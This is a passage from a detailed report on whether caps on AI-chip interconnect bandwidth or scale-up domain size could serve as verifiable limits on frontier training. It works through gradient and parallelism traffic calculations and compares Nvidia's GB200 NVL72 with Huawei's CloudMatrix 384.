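# Interconnect bandwidth and scale-up domain size as limits on frontier AI training clusters

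## What an interconnect cap would limit, and why it is proposed

An interconnect cap is a legal or technical limit on the network that joins AI chips into one large computer. It could restrict how fast each chip sends data, how many chips share the fastest links, or how many chips a cluster may contain. Researchers who study how rival governments might police an agreement on AI have proposed such caps to complement or replace limits on computing power. They reason that developers build the most capable models by having many thousands of chips work on one calculation and exchange results every few seconds. If the exchange becomes slow enough, the chips can no longer train a large model together, though a small group of them can still run one.

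### How a cluster trains a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. It often serves as a worked example because Meta published the details of its training. Pretraining, which has traditionally taken most of the computing, sets the weights by making the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Inference is running the finished model on input text to produce an answer, without changing the weights.

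In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were and works backward to calculate the gradient, a list with one correction for every weight. The software applies these corrections before the next step begins. No single chip could process a batch in reasonable time, so developers load copies of the model onto many groups of chips and give each copy a share of the text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the published figures for Llama, with one copy on each "pod" of 128 Nvidia H100 chips and a batch of about 16 million tokens every 6.2 seconds. At roughly 131,000 tokens per pod, that requires 128 copies, or some 16,000 chips.

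The copies of the model must stay identical, but each ends a step with a gradient computed from different text, so all of them need the average gradient before they can continue. They get it through an exchange called an all-reduce, which gives every participant the sum or average of everyone's data. At two bytes per value, Llama's gradient takes up about 810 gigabytes, and each pod has to send and receive at least that much in every step.

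Other traffic flows inside each copy. Llama does not fit in the memory of one chip, so every chip in a pod holds part of the model and passes intermediate results to the others as the model processes text. Inference needs this internal traffic too, but it does not need the gradient exchange, because a copy that is answering users does not depend on any other copy (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*). The proposals for capping networks rely on that difference.

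### Chips, scale-up domains and scale-out networks

Data moves fastest between a chip and its own memory. Nvidia specifies 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) for its Blackwell Ultra chip.

The next level is the scale-up domain, a group of chips that share the fastest links and can read and write each other's memory directly. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) gives 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for each Nvidia B200 chip over NVLink, Nvidia's own link technology, in domains that have grown from 8 chips to 72. The scale-out network joins many domains into a cluster using Ethernet or InfiniBand equipment. Current high-end adapters reach 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 100 GB/s, per port, according to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), and several chips may have to share a port. Even a chip with its own port therefore exchanges data with the rest of the cluster at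 about a ninth of the speed it has within its domain.

The size of a scale-up domain depends more on the machine than on the chip. The cluster in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) has eight Blackwell Ultra chips in each domain, so any closely coupled group of nine or more has to use the slower network between domains. Nvidia also sells the same generation of chip in racks of 72 that form a single domain.

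Published speeds for these links differ in their units and in whether they count one direction or both. Network engineers usually count in bits (b) and chip makers in bytes (B), which are eight bits each. Links carry data in both directions at once, and some publications count one direction while others add the two. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives 1.8 TB/s per chip for the 72-chip rack, which is the same 900 GB/s counted in both directions. The 130 TB/s it gives for the whole rack, the aggregate domain bandwidth, is 72 times 1.8 TB/s, so it also counts both directions.

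| Link | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, per Blackwell chip | 900 GB/s (7,200 Gb/s) | 1,800 GB/s (14,400 Gb/s) |
| Scale-out port | 100 GB/s (800 Gb/s) | 200 GB/s (1,600 Gb/s) |

Specialists also confuse one-way and two-way bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that the links inside their test servers, at about 32 GB/s one-way, were roughly 20 times slower than the 600 GB/s of a well-equipped server with Nvidia's older A100 chips. But 600 GB/s is the two-way figure. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* gives a one-way figure of 300 GB/s for the A100, which makes the gap closer to tenfold. The error doesn't affect their results, which concern traffic between servers. In a treaty it would matter a good deal, because a ceiling of 1 TB/s per chip would prohibit a Blackwell chip if the drafters meant two-way bandwidth but permit it if they meant one-way.

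### Link speed, domain size, cluster size

A cap on link speed could apply to every link a chip has, or only to the links that leave a small group. Scher and Thiergart work out an example of the narrower kind. They would leave the network inside a 128-chip pod alone and hold traffic between pods to 1 megabit per second in each direction, enough for the tokens of a text service and far too little for gradients. The idea descends from the "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues proposed in 2024, a small group of tightly networked chips that nobody can easily connect to others. (A pod in this sense is simply the set of chips that holds one copy of the model. Llama's pods each spanned sixteen eight-chip servers, so a pod and a scale-up domain need not coincide.)

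A cap on domain size would instead limit the number of chips per scale-up domain and leave link speeds unchanged. It would constrain traffic within each copy of the model rather than traffic between copies. If a copy needs more chips than one domain may hold, some of its internal traffic has to go over the scale-out network. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* includes a workload in which a group of 16 chips needs 235 to 470 GB/s of effective bandwidth per chip, two to five times what an 800 Gb/s port supplies. Inference has the same kind of internal traffic, so a cap on domain size would probably burden the use of large models as well as their training.

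The bluntest option is to limit how many chips any network, fast or slow, may connect. The difficulty is defining what counts as one cluster. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could collectively carry out a large training run. This is one reason they propose that inspectors track chips rather than look for large data centres.

### Why cap the network instead of the computing

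The standard unit for measuring training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. (FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed.) The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. A treaty could set a ceiling in the same unit, and most proposals for limiting compute do something similar.

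It is hard for one government to check another's total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them. Counters on the chip could in principle confirm these figures. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take a further four years before enough chips carried them.

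A FLOP count also depends on the format of the numbers. The 72-chip Nvidia rack performs 360 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*. On 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough, chips of this kind run about twice as fast. An inspector who knows only how many chips ran and for how long cannot tell which speed to use when calculating the total. A treaty would also have to settle how many 8-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation.

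A further problem between rival states is that their chips differ. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, as China tried to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. But two chips with the same rated speed can reach different fractions of it in a real training run, and each side would want a low conversion rate for its own chips.

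Networks look easier to police because they consist of cables, switches and adapters that an inspector can see and count. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of their limit as high and estimate that it would take less than two years to develop. It would require physical access to the data centre and security cameras, but no access to the developer's code. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a limiter needs to measure only the volume of traffic, so the developer could encrypt the contents to keep customers' data private. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a Llama pod needs 131 GB/s in each direction for training and 85 KB/s for inference. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth, so it seems the limit would not have to be set very precisely.

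These advantages depend on inspectors already knowing where the chips are, since a cap on declared machines does not limit hidden ones. Inspectors must also be confident that no other channel connects the pods. Owners can replace network equipment, and Scher and Thiergart concede that a restriction meant to last for decades would need a more permanent basis. Capping bandwidth also leaves some disputes over units, as the example of the 1 TB/s ceiling shows.

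### Where matters stand

No treaty caps interconnect today. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that international proposals for governing compute were at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. The nearest precedent is the bandwidth threshold in the chip export rules that the United States issued unilaterally in October 2022.

In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the U.S. and Chinese governments would hold talks on AI risks and open a channel for serious incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke (2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he offered no details. The Chinese account of the meeting by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions human control of AI but no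 limits on hardware. As of early December, the next meeting was due in the middle of the month at the G20 summit in Miami.

Negotiators considering an interconnect cap would need to know whether training requires the bandwidth it would remove. The estimate of 131 GB/s assumes that all copies of the model average their gradients at every step. In low-communication training, groups of chips work independently for many steps and only rarely exchange compressed updates. Scher and Thiergart themselves think such methods could likely cut the traffic 10,000-fold. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task and learns from their scores, may also remain possible under a cap, because most of the work is inference, which the cap allows. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limit would prevent such training.

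A cap could also affect the United States and China unequally, depending on what it limits. Nvidia's largest domain in its current racks has 72 chips, while Huawei has built an all-optical domain with 384, as *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) describes. A limit of 100 chips per scale-up domain would allow Nvidia's system and ban Huawei's. A limit on per-chip link bandwidth could do the reverse, because Huawei connects more chips with slower links.

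## Calculations of how much data a training run must move

How much bandwidth a training run needs depends on how its developers divide the work among chips. They have to divide it because one chip's memory is far too small. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (Nvidia, 2026) estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B takes roughly 12,900 GB of memory, and an H100 has 80 GB. The weights take up only 810 GB of the total. The rest holds the gradients, the data that the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) keeps from one step to the next, and the activations (the intermediate results the model computes for each token).

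### Four ways to divide the work

Developers of large models usually combine several of the following methods, and each method produces its own kind of traffic.

| Method | What it divides | What the chips send | How often | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch of text | Gradients | Once per step | Scale-out |
| Tensor parallelism | Each weight matrix | Partial results for every token | Several times per layer | Scale-up |
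| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | Activations for every token | At each boundary between blocks of layers | Scale-out |
| Expert parallelism | The sub-networks within a layer | Activations, to the chosen sub-networks and back | Twice per layer, forward and again backward | Scale-up, if the group fits |

In **data parallelism**, copies of the model process different text and then average their gradients, a step for which the standard procedure is a ring all-reduce. Suppose N chips, one from each copy, hold gradients for the same part of the model. Each chip cuts its gradients into N pieces. In every round it passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on in the next round. After N − 1 rounds each chip has the finished sum for one piece, and another N − 1 rounds distribute the finished sums to all the chips. Each chip sends 1/N of its data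 per round, for a total of 2(N − 1)/N times the data it holds, or nearly twice as much when N is large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that chips cannot send less than this unless the switches do some of the adding, which can roughly halve the traffic.

The gradients of a model with a trillion weights take up 2 TB at two bytes each. If 64 chips hold each copy of the model, each chip handles 31.25 GB of gradients and sends about 62.5 GB per step. A 400 Gb/s port carries 50 GB/s, so the exchange takes 1.25 seconds. If each copy instead sat at a separate site with a single 100 Mb/s line, it would have to send 4 TB through that line. One step would take about 3.7 days, and a large run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

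For Llama the same formula gives about 1,620 GB per step for each 128-chip pod. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 131 GB/s counts the gradient only once, so a ring all-reduce would need about 260 GB/s. Divided among 128 chips, however, even that is only 2 GB/s each, about a twenty-fifth of what a 400 Gb/s port supplies. (Exchanging gradients in 32-bit precision would double the figure.)

**Tensor parallelism** creates much more traffic than the gradient exchange. Each chip multiplies the activations by its own slice of a weight matrix, which yields a partial sum for every token. The chips must add up these partial sums before the next multiplication, so they run an all-reduce, normally twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Llama has 126 layers and represents each token by 16,384 values. Suppose each eight-chip server splits its matrices eight ways and holds a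 sixteenth of the layers. Each chip then sends about 240 GB per step, nearly twenty times its share of the gradient exchange. This takes about half a second over the H100's NVLink, at 450 GB/s one-way. It would take 4.7 seconds over a 400 Gb/s port, compared with 6.2 seconds for the whole step.

Simulations in *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) gave a similar result. They started with a small Llama model on 64 H100s and increased both the model's size and the number of chips sharing each matrix, so more traffic had to leave the eight-chip servers. The running time hardly changed with 3,000 GB/s between servers, but communication overhead grew rapidly with scale when the bandwidth was 80 GB/s.

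**Pipeline parallelism** needs the least bandwidth. Each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers and passes one set of activations per token to the next group. In the same Llama layout, a server sends about 4 GB forward and 4 GB backward per step, or roughly a gigabyte per chip. The main drawback is idle time, because later groups wait for the first results and earlier groups wait for the last. With P groups and a batch cut into m pieces, the fraction of time spent idle is (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m), which is 48% for sixteen groups and sixteen pieces. Giving each group eight separate blocks of layers reduces this to about 10%, but requires eight times as many transfers.

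**Expert parallelism** is used for mixture-of-experts models, which replace the large sub-network in a layer with many small ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 685 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because its router picks eight of 256 experts in each such layer. Developers put the experts on different chips, so every token's activations have to be sent to the chosen experts and back.

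In one such exchange, a chip sends about T × K × h × (G − 1)/G values, where T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, h the number of values per token and G the number of chips that share the experts. With 4,096 tokens, eight experts, 7,168 values, 64 chips and two bytes per value, the chip sends about 460 MB. At 50 GB/s the exchange should take about 9 milliseconds, and Nvidia measured 9.2 milliseconds for an ordinary exchange among 64 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 requires 116 exchanges in each forward pass and another 116 in each backward pass.

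### Hiding communication behind computation

Chips can often compute and communicate at the same time. Training software computes gradients from the last layer to the first, so copies of the model can average gradients for the late layers while still computing those for the early ones. In *Mixture-of-Kittens*, Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026) express the time for a mixture-of-experts layer as the longest of its computing, memory access and communication times, plus any time the software fails to overlap.

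A cap on interconnect bandwidth therefore barely slows a training run until communication takes longer than any other part of the step. After that, every further cut in bandwidth slows the run in proportion. At 400 Gb/s, Llama's gradient exchange would take about a quarter of a second per step, so it would still fit within the step if the link were ten times slower.

In practice, some communication does not overlap with computation. In *MoFa*, Zhao, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a performance model whose predictions came within 3% of measured speeds for three language models. They calculated that increasing the number of chips training Llama 3.1 405B from 64 to 8,192 would achieve only 83% of ideal scaling, even with a large batch and overlap switched on, mainly because the software could not hide the whole gradient exchange.

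Overlapping communication with computation also uses up resources. On H100s, expert exchanges took 30–40% of DeepSeek-V3's training time even after Nvidia had adopted faster communication routines. Nvidia's engineers then interleaved the forward pass for one piece of text with the backward pass for another, which cut the time spent waiting for exchanges to under 5% of training time. But each chip had to reserve 20 of its processing units for communication, which made its matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient. The overlap also needed extra memory, and there was enough only because the engineers had switched to 8-bit numbers.

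### A ceiling calculated in 2024

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month training run could get before data movement left chips idle. They represented a language model as a stack of matrix multiplications. For each size of run, a program searched combinations of the four methods for the fastest layout. The baseline assumed eight-chip H100 servers joined by InfiniBand and 20 training tokens per weight. The calculation ignored chip failures and assumed that the router spreads tokens evenly over the experts, so the results are probably optimistic.

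Utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and at 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. That scale was roughly two orders of magnitude above the largest run of the time. At an assumed growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, developers would reach it in about three years.

Beyond this point, larger runs are still possible but waste more of the hardware. Latency, the minimum delay of each operation however little data it involves, sets a firmer limit. In the simple version of the calculation, each step passes forward and then backward through 100 layers with two multiplications each, for a total of 400 sequential operations. At 9 microseconds per operation, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the run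 processes about 9 × 10^15 tokens, enough to train a model with about 4 × 10^14 weights. Training that model takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding chips does not raise this limit.

Both limits depend heavily on batch size. A larger batch gives every chip more work between exchanges and reduces the number of steps. But above the critical batch size, extra text hardly improves the gradient, and researchers disagree about how fast this threshold rises as models improve. In the formula, the ceiling rises with the square of the batch size. In the baseline, the batch grows with the sixth root of training compute. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph substituted a faster rule published by DeepSeek, close to the cube root, the ceiling moved from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. They considered this rather optimistic, but changing one assumption moved the ceiling by five orders of magnitude, so the figure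 cannot be used to predict where training will stop.

Their hardware variations are more useful for judging a cap. If NVLink could connect every chip in the cluster, the ceiling for dense models would rise 20-fold, to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Cutting all latencies to a tenth would instead raise it fivefold. Doing both would raise it to 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

Developers do not appear to have come close to the ceiling soon after the paper came out. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. That is about 300 times below the ceiling. But later work showed that communication takes up substantial training time well before 10^28 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each token goes to a single expert, which keeps expert traffic small. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight, and Nvidia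 reports that before optimisation this kind of traffic typically takes 20–60% of training time. Nvidia's benchmarks used only 128 to 1,024 chips.

Models without experts also lose speed earlier. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) compared domain sizes for a model with 480 billion weights and a batch of 16 million tokens. Domain size made little difference on 8,000 chips. On 32,000 chips, each chip reached 87% of a reference speed with 32-chip domains but only 68% with eight-chip domains. The gap arises because spreading a fixed batch over more chips leaves each copy of the model with less text, so the pipeline idles for longer and less of the gradient exchange can overlap with computation. Over three months, 32,000 H100s would perform on the order of 10^26 FLOP.

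### What a larger scale-up domain does for training

A larger domain keeps more of the tensor and expert traffic on the fastest links. Mixture-of-experts models gain most because they have many weights to spread over chips but do little computing per token, which leaves little computation to overlap with the traffic. Nvidia tested its optimised routine for expert traffic with expert groups of eight and 64 chips. On GB200 racks, where all 64 chips share one domain, the larger group raised the time to send tokens to the experts from 0.39 to 0.68 milliseconds. On H100 servers, with eight chips per domain, the time rose from 0.66 to 4.6 milliseconds. Before optimisation, expert traffic took about 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time on the GB200 racks and 40–60% on the H100 servers.

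These figures overstate the effect of a cap on domain size, because they keep the expert group at 64 chips in both cases. A developer restricted to small domains would choose another layout. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched for the best layout at each domain size, holding the chip, model and cluster size constant. The table gives their modelled time per training step for DeepSeek-V3.

| Chips per scale-up domain | 1,024-chip cluster | 8,192-chip cluster |
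|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.0 s | 60.5 s |
| 16 | 53.6 s | 55.3 s |
| 32 | 51.9 s | 52.4 s |
| 64 | 51.3 s | 51.8 s |
| 128 | 50.5 s | 51.4 s |
| 256 | 49.4 s | 51.4 s |

A step takes 18–19% longer with eight-chip domains than with 256-chip domains. Most of the benefit comes from enlarging domains to 32 chips, and going from 32 to 256 saves only 2–5%. With eight-chip domains, the best layout kept each expert group within a domain, so on the larger cluster the chips spent less time on expert exchanges than with 256-chip domains (2.3 seconds against 3.9). The slowdown came from computation, which took 46.8 seconds instead of 41.0. When fewer chips pool their tokens, each expert receives smaller portions of work, and chips multiply small matrices less efficiently.

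Arfeen and colleagues' result for 32,000 chips implies a somewhat larger penalty, with training taking about 28% longer on eight-chip domains than on 32-chip domains. Nvidia's fully tuned runs of DeepSeek-V3 allow a rough check. Each GB200 chip sustained 1,048 × 10^12 operations per second, 2.8 times the 368 × 10^12 of each H100. By the specifications in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Blackwell chips of this type have about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100, so domain size, memory and software together explain only a further speedup of about a quarter.

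None of this is a controlled measurement. Zhao and colleagues changed only the domain size but modeled the effect, while Nvidia ran real machines that also differed in many other ways. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* declines to compare its throughput on eight-chip domains with Nvidia's results for this reason. Still, because the estimates come from different methods, a penalty of 15–30% for going back to eight-chip domains seems a fair reading.

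Software can matter as much as domain size. Sul and colleagues found that programs written for older clusters often ran poorly on 72-chip racks. Rewriting the expert layers raised the throughput of a production run on 512 chips by 41%, more than the gain Zhao and colleagues modelled from a domain 32 times larger. A state with small domains might therefore lose little ground to one with large domains if the first has better software.

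Large domains also have drawbacks. When one chip fails, the rest of its tensor-parallel group has to stop. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that with groups of 64, a failure of 0.1% of the chips can leave only 94% of a cluster available, although they propose a way to recover most of the loss. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* notes that a switch has a fixed capacity, so every chip added to a domain leaves less bandwidth for the others. When its model includes the time chips spend coordinating, the best design has fewer chips per domain and more bandwidth for each.

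The point at which gains level off could still move as models grow. *MixNet* (2025) includes a simulation of DeepSeek-V3 with expert groups of 128 chips on Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A group of that size doesn't fit in one rack, so it has to send part of its traffic over the scale-out network.

### Effects on inference

Inference needs less memory than training, so it benefits from larger domains under different conditions. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* estimates that the weights of Llama 3.1 405B fit on 13 H100s, while the weights, gradients and optimiser states for training need at least 102. A domain too small to hold one copy of a model during training may therefore be large enough to serve it.

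For mixture-of-experts models, the gain from spreading experts over more chips depends on how many requests the operator handles at once. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its experts spread over eight and then 64 chips of a single rack. With 128 tokens per chip, an expert layer took 182 microseconds on eight chips and 103 on 64. With a single token per chip, or with very large batches, the wider spread did not reduce each chip's work. The 43% saving applies to one kind of layer at a favourable load, so it cannot be compared with the training figures, which cover a whole step.

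In reinforcement learning, the same chips may both generate attempts and train on them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that its software was assigning chips to expert groups without regard to rack boundaries, and that keeping each group inside one NVLink domain raised overall throughput by 20%. That figure covers both generation and training, and it measures the benefit of careful placement on existing racks.

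### Which network pretraining cannot do without

Standard pretraining of a frontier model needs a fast cluster network, and losing the scale-out layer would hurt it most. Without that layer, no run could use more chips than one scale-up domain contains. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days takes about 8,100 Nvidia B200 chips. A single 72-chip rack would need more than 18 years for the same run. Connecting the pods at the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart propose would hardly help, because one gradient exchange would take about 150 days.

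The network does not have to be as fast as the ones developers now buy, though. Llama's gradients could be exchanged within the training step at around 16 Gb/s per chip. A cap that cut scale-out ports from 400 to 100 Gb/s would probably have little effect on a dense model of that size, as long as tensor traffic stayed inside the servers. The cap would have to be far stricter to stop such a run.

The scale-up layer carries much more data, and slowing it affects training sooner. Moving all of Llama's tensor traffic to 400 Gb/s ports would make each step about two-thirds longer if the layout stayed the same. Reducing domains to eight chips would slow training by perhaps 15–30%, which a developer could make up for by using more chips or training for a few more weeks. A cap on domain size would therefore make large training runs slower or more expensive, but could not by itself prevent them.

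All these calculations assume a gradient exchange at every step. Rahman estimates that with low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, training over 100 Mb/s connections would cost about three times as much as training in one place.

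## Nvidia's copper racks and Huawei's optical supernodes

Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the GB200 NVL72, joins its Blackwell chips with copper cables and switches. Huawei's 384-chip domain, the CloudMatrix 384, spreads its Ascend 910C chips over 16 racks and joins them with optical fibre. (Huawei sells the same hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. CloudMatrix is the name its cloud business uses.)

### Inside the two machines

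The switches in Nvidia's rack have enough capacity for all 72 chips to send and receive at full speed at once, according to a report on Huawei's chip plans by the research group Epoch AI. This kind of network, which engineers call non-blocking, lets software assign closely coupled work to any group of chips in the rack without losing speed.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes Huawei's network, which has two levels of switches. Twelve of the racks hold a total of 48 servers, and the other four hold only switches. Each server contains eight Ascend chips, four general-purpose processors and seven switch chips. Data bound for another server crosses the circuit board to one of these switch chips, then travels to a switch in one of the four switch racks, and from there to a switch chip in the destination server. The route has the same number of steps for every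 pair of servers, even two in the same rack. Huawei reports that traffic between servers has less than 3% lower bandwidth than traffic inside a server and takes less than a microsecond longer.

This layout also limits the machine to 384 AI chips. Each second-level switch chip has 48 ports and needs one for every server, so the machine can hold at most 48 servers of eight AI chips each. A larger domain would need switches with more ports, another level of switching or a different kind of network.

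### Why copper is short and optics are costly

An electrical signal fades as it travels along a wire, and fades sooner at higher data rates. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu (2025), said that high-bandwidth copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. Within that distance, copper is usually the best choice because a passive copper cable is just a wire with a connector at each end, so it costs little, draws no power of its own and seldom fails.

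An optical link needs a module at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. Xu said Huawei's version has a range of more than 200 metres. But every module costs money, uses power and can fail. If 1% of modules failed each year (a rate chosen only for illustration), a machine with 6,912 of them would lose one about every five days.

In 2022, before Huawei built its optical system, Nvidia announced one that would have joined 256 H100 chips, but it never put the system into production. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes this to the cost, power use and unreliability that came with so many optical modules and two levels of switches.

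Huawei accepted the same drawbacks and tried to engineer around them. Xu conceded that ordinary optical cables were not reliable enough for a supernode. He said that for its later machines, Huawei had redesigned the optical parts and added a mechanism that detects a faulty path within 100 nanoseconds and switches to another without affecting running software. He claimed a hundredfold gain in reliability, but no published failure data supports this.

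### Checking the published comparison

Most comparisons of the two machines rely on SemiAnalysis's figures. The table takes them from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, and BF16 is a 16-bit number format common in training.

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
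|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3× |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | 16× |
| Dense BF16 compute | 180 PFLOPS | 300 PFLOPS | 1.7× |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one-way, all chips | 518,400 Gb/s | 1,075,200 Gb/s | 2.1× |
| Scale-up bandwidth, one-way, per chip | 7,200 Gb/s | 2,800 Gb/s | 0.4× |
| Scale-out bandwidth, one-way, all chips | 28,800 Gb/s | 153,600 Gb/s | 5.3× |
| High-bandwidth memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6× |
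| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1× |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9× |

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* gives 360 PFLOPS for Nvidia's rack, twice the 180 PFLOPS used here. The higher figure matches the rate for sparse matrices, where the chip skips half the multiplications because the values are zero. The lower figure is the dense rate, which is the right one for comparing ordinary training.

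Huawei's own publications support the estimate of its computing power. Its paper reports that each chip processes 6,688 tokens of input per second, or 4.45 tokens per second for every TFLOPS (a thousandth of a PFLOPS). Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1,500 TFLOPS per chip on 8-bit numbers. If the chip runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, as is usual, 384 chips deliver about 290 PFLOPS, which is close to Xu's figure of "up to 300".

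SemiAnalysis's bandwidth figure of 2,800 Gb/s (350 GB/s) per chip may be slightly low. Xu said that the 2 TB/s of the next chip, the Ascend 950, was 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C, which implies that the 910C has 800 GB/s two-way, or 400 GB/s one-way. Epoch AI also uses 400 GB/s. At that rate, Huawei's whole machine has about 2.4 times the scale-up bandwidth of Nvidia's rack.

Publications disagree about the 6,912 optical modules as well. Patel and colleagues describe them as 400 Gb/s parts, while Tom's Hardware lists 800 Gb/s. Huawei's wiring shows that 400 Gb/s is correct. Each server has 112 links to the second-level switches, or 5,376 in total. At the bandwidth SemiAnalysis gives, each link carries 200 Gb/s, so one 400 Gb/s module can serve two links. With modules at both ends, the scale-up network needs 5,376 modules, or 14 per chip, the number in SemiAnalysis's headline. The remaining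 1,536 would be for the scale-out network.

SemiAnalysis's other headline, "0% copper", is true only of the cables, because signals still cross copper on the circuit board between each chip and its first switch. That copper probably ends at the server, since Huawei's paper shows servers in the same rack communicating through the separate switch racks. Epoch AI, however, writes that the machine uses copper within racks.

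Power is the least certain entry in the table. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei's machine draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's, but the table's figures give 3.9. Per operation, it uses 2.5 times as much by their text and 2.3 times as much by the table. Huawei's paper is little help here because it focuses on how the machine serves models to users.

### Why weaker chips led to larger domains

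One Ascend 910C delivers 780 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision, compared with 2,500 for a Blackwell chip, so Huawei needs 231 chips to match one Nvidia rack. Huawei's racks hold 32 chips each, so copper could have connected about 64 chips across two racks, for a total of 50 PFLOPS. To match the computing power of Nvidia's domain, Huawei had to connect many racks, which required optics.

The chips are weak largely because of manufacturing limits. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China. Epoch AI estimates that the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the process Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Xu expected the Chinese mainland to lag in manufacturing for "a relatively long time", and presented supernodes as Huawei's answer.

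Electricity is also less of a constraint in China. Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese developers are short of advanced chips but have plenty of power, so it makes sense for them to use more power to get more out of many weak chips. Nvidia has less reason to make that trade-off. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips are strong enough that most of the heavy traffic can stay within a group of 72, and a domain of thousands would add switches, optical modules and failures.

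Huawei moved further in the same direction with the Ascend 950. The chip has two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to get more working chips out of SMIC's factories. Xu gave the 950's 8-bit speed as 1,000 TFLOPS, well below the 1,500 that Huawei's paper implies for the 910C, though the first rate is for floating-point numbers and the second for integers. The chip's interconnect bandwidth, however, rose 2.5-fold.

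Huawei also argues that large domains make training more efficient. At its September 2026 conference, deputy chairman David Wang cited a company simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster. Building the cluster from supernodes of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers raised the share of computing power in productive use 2.75-fold, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (Yang, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the speech. Wang said communication took more than 40% of training time in the conventional cluster. At 40%, eliminating communication time entirely would speed up training only 1.7-fold. A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take about 64% of the time, or supernodes to help in another way. The claimed gain is also far larger than independent estimates suggest, which put the penalty for small domains at 15–30%, although Huawei simulated a larger cluster and probably a larger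 model.

### From announcement to deployment

Huawei has repeatedly launched supernodes much smaller than the ones it announced.

| Huawei system | Announced maximum | Shown or launched | Status in September 2026 |
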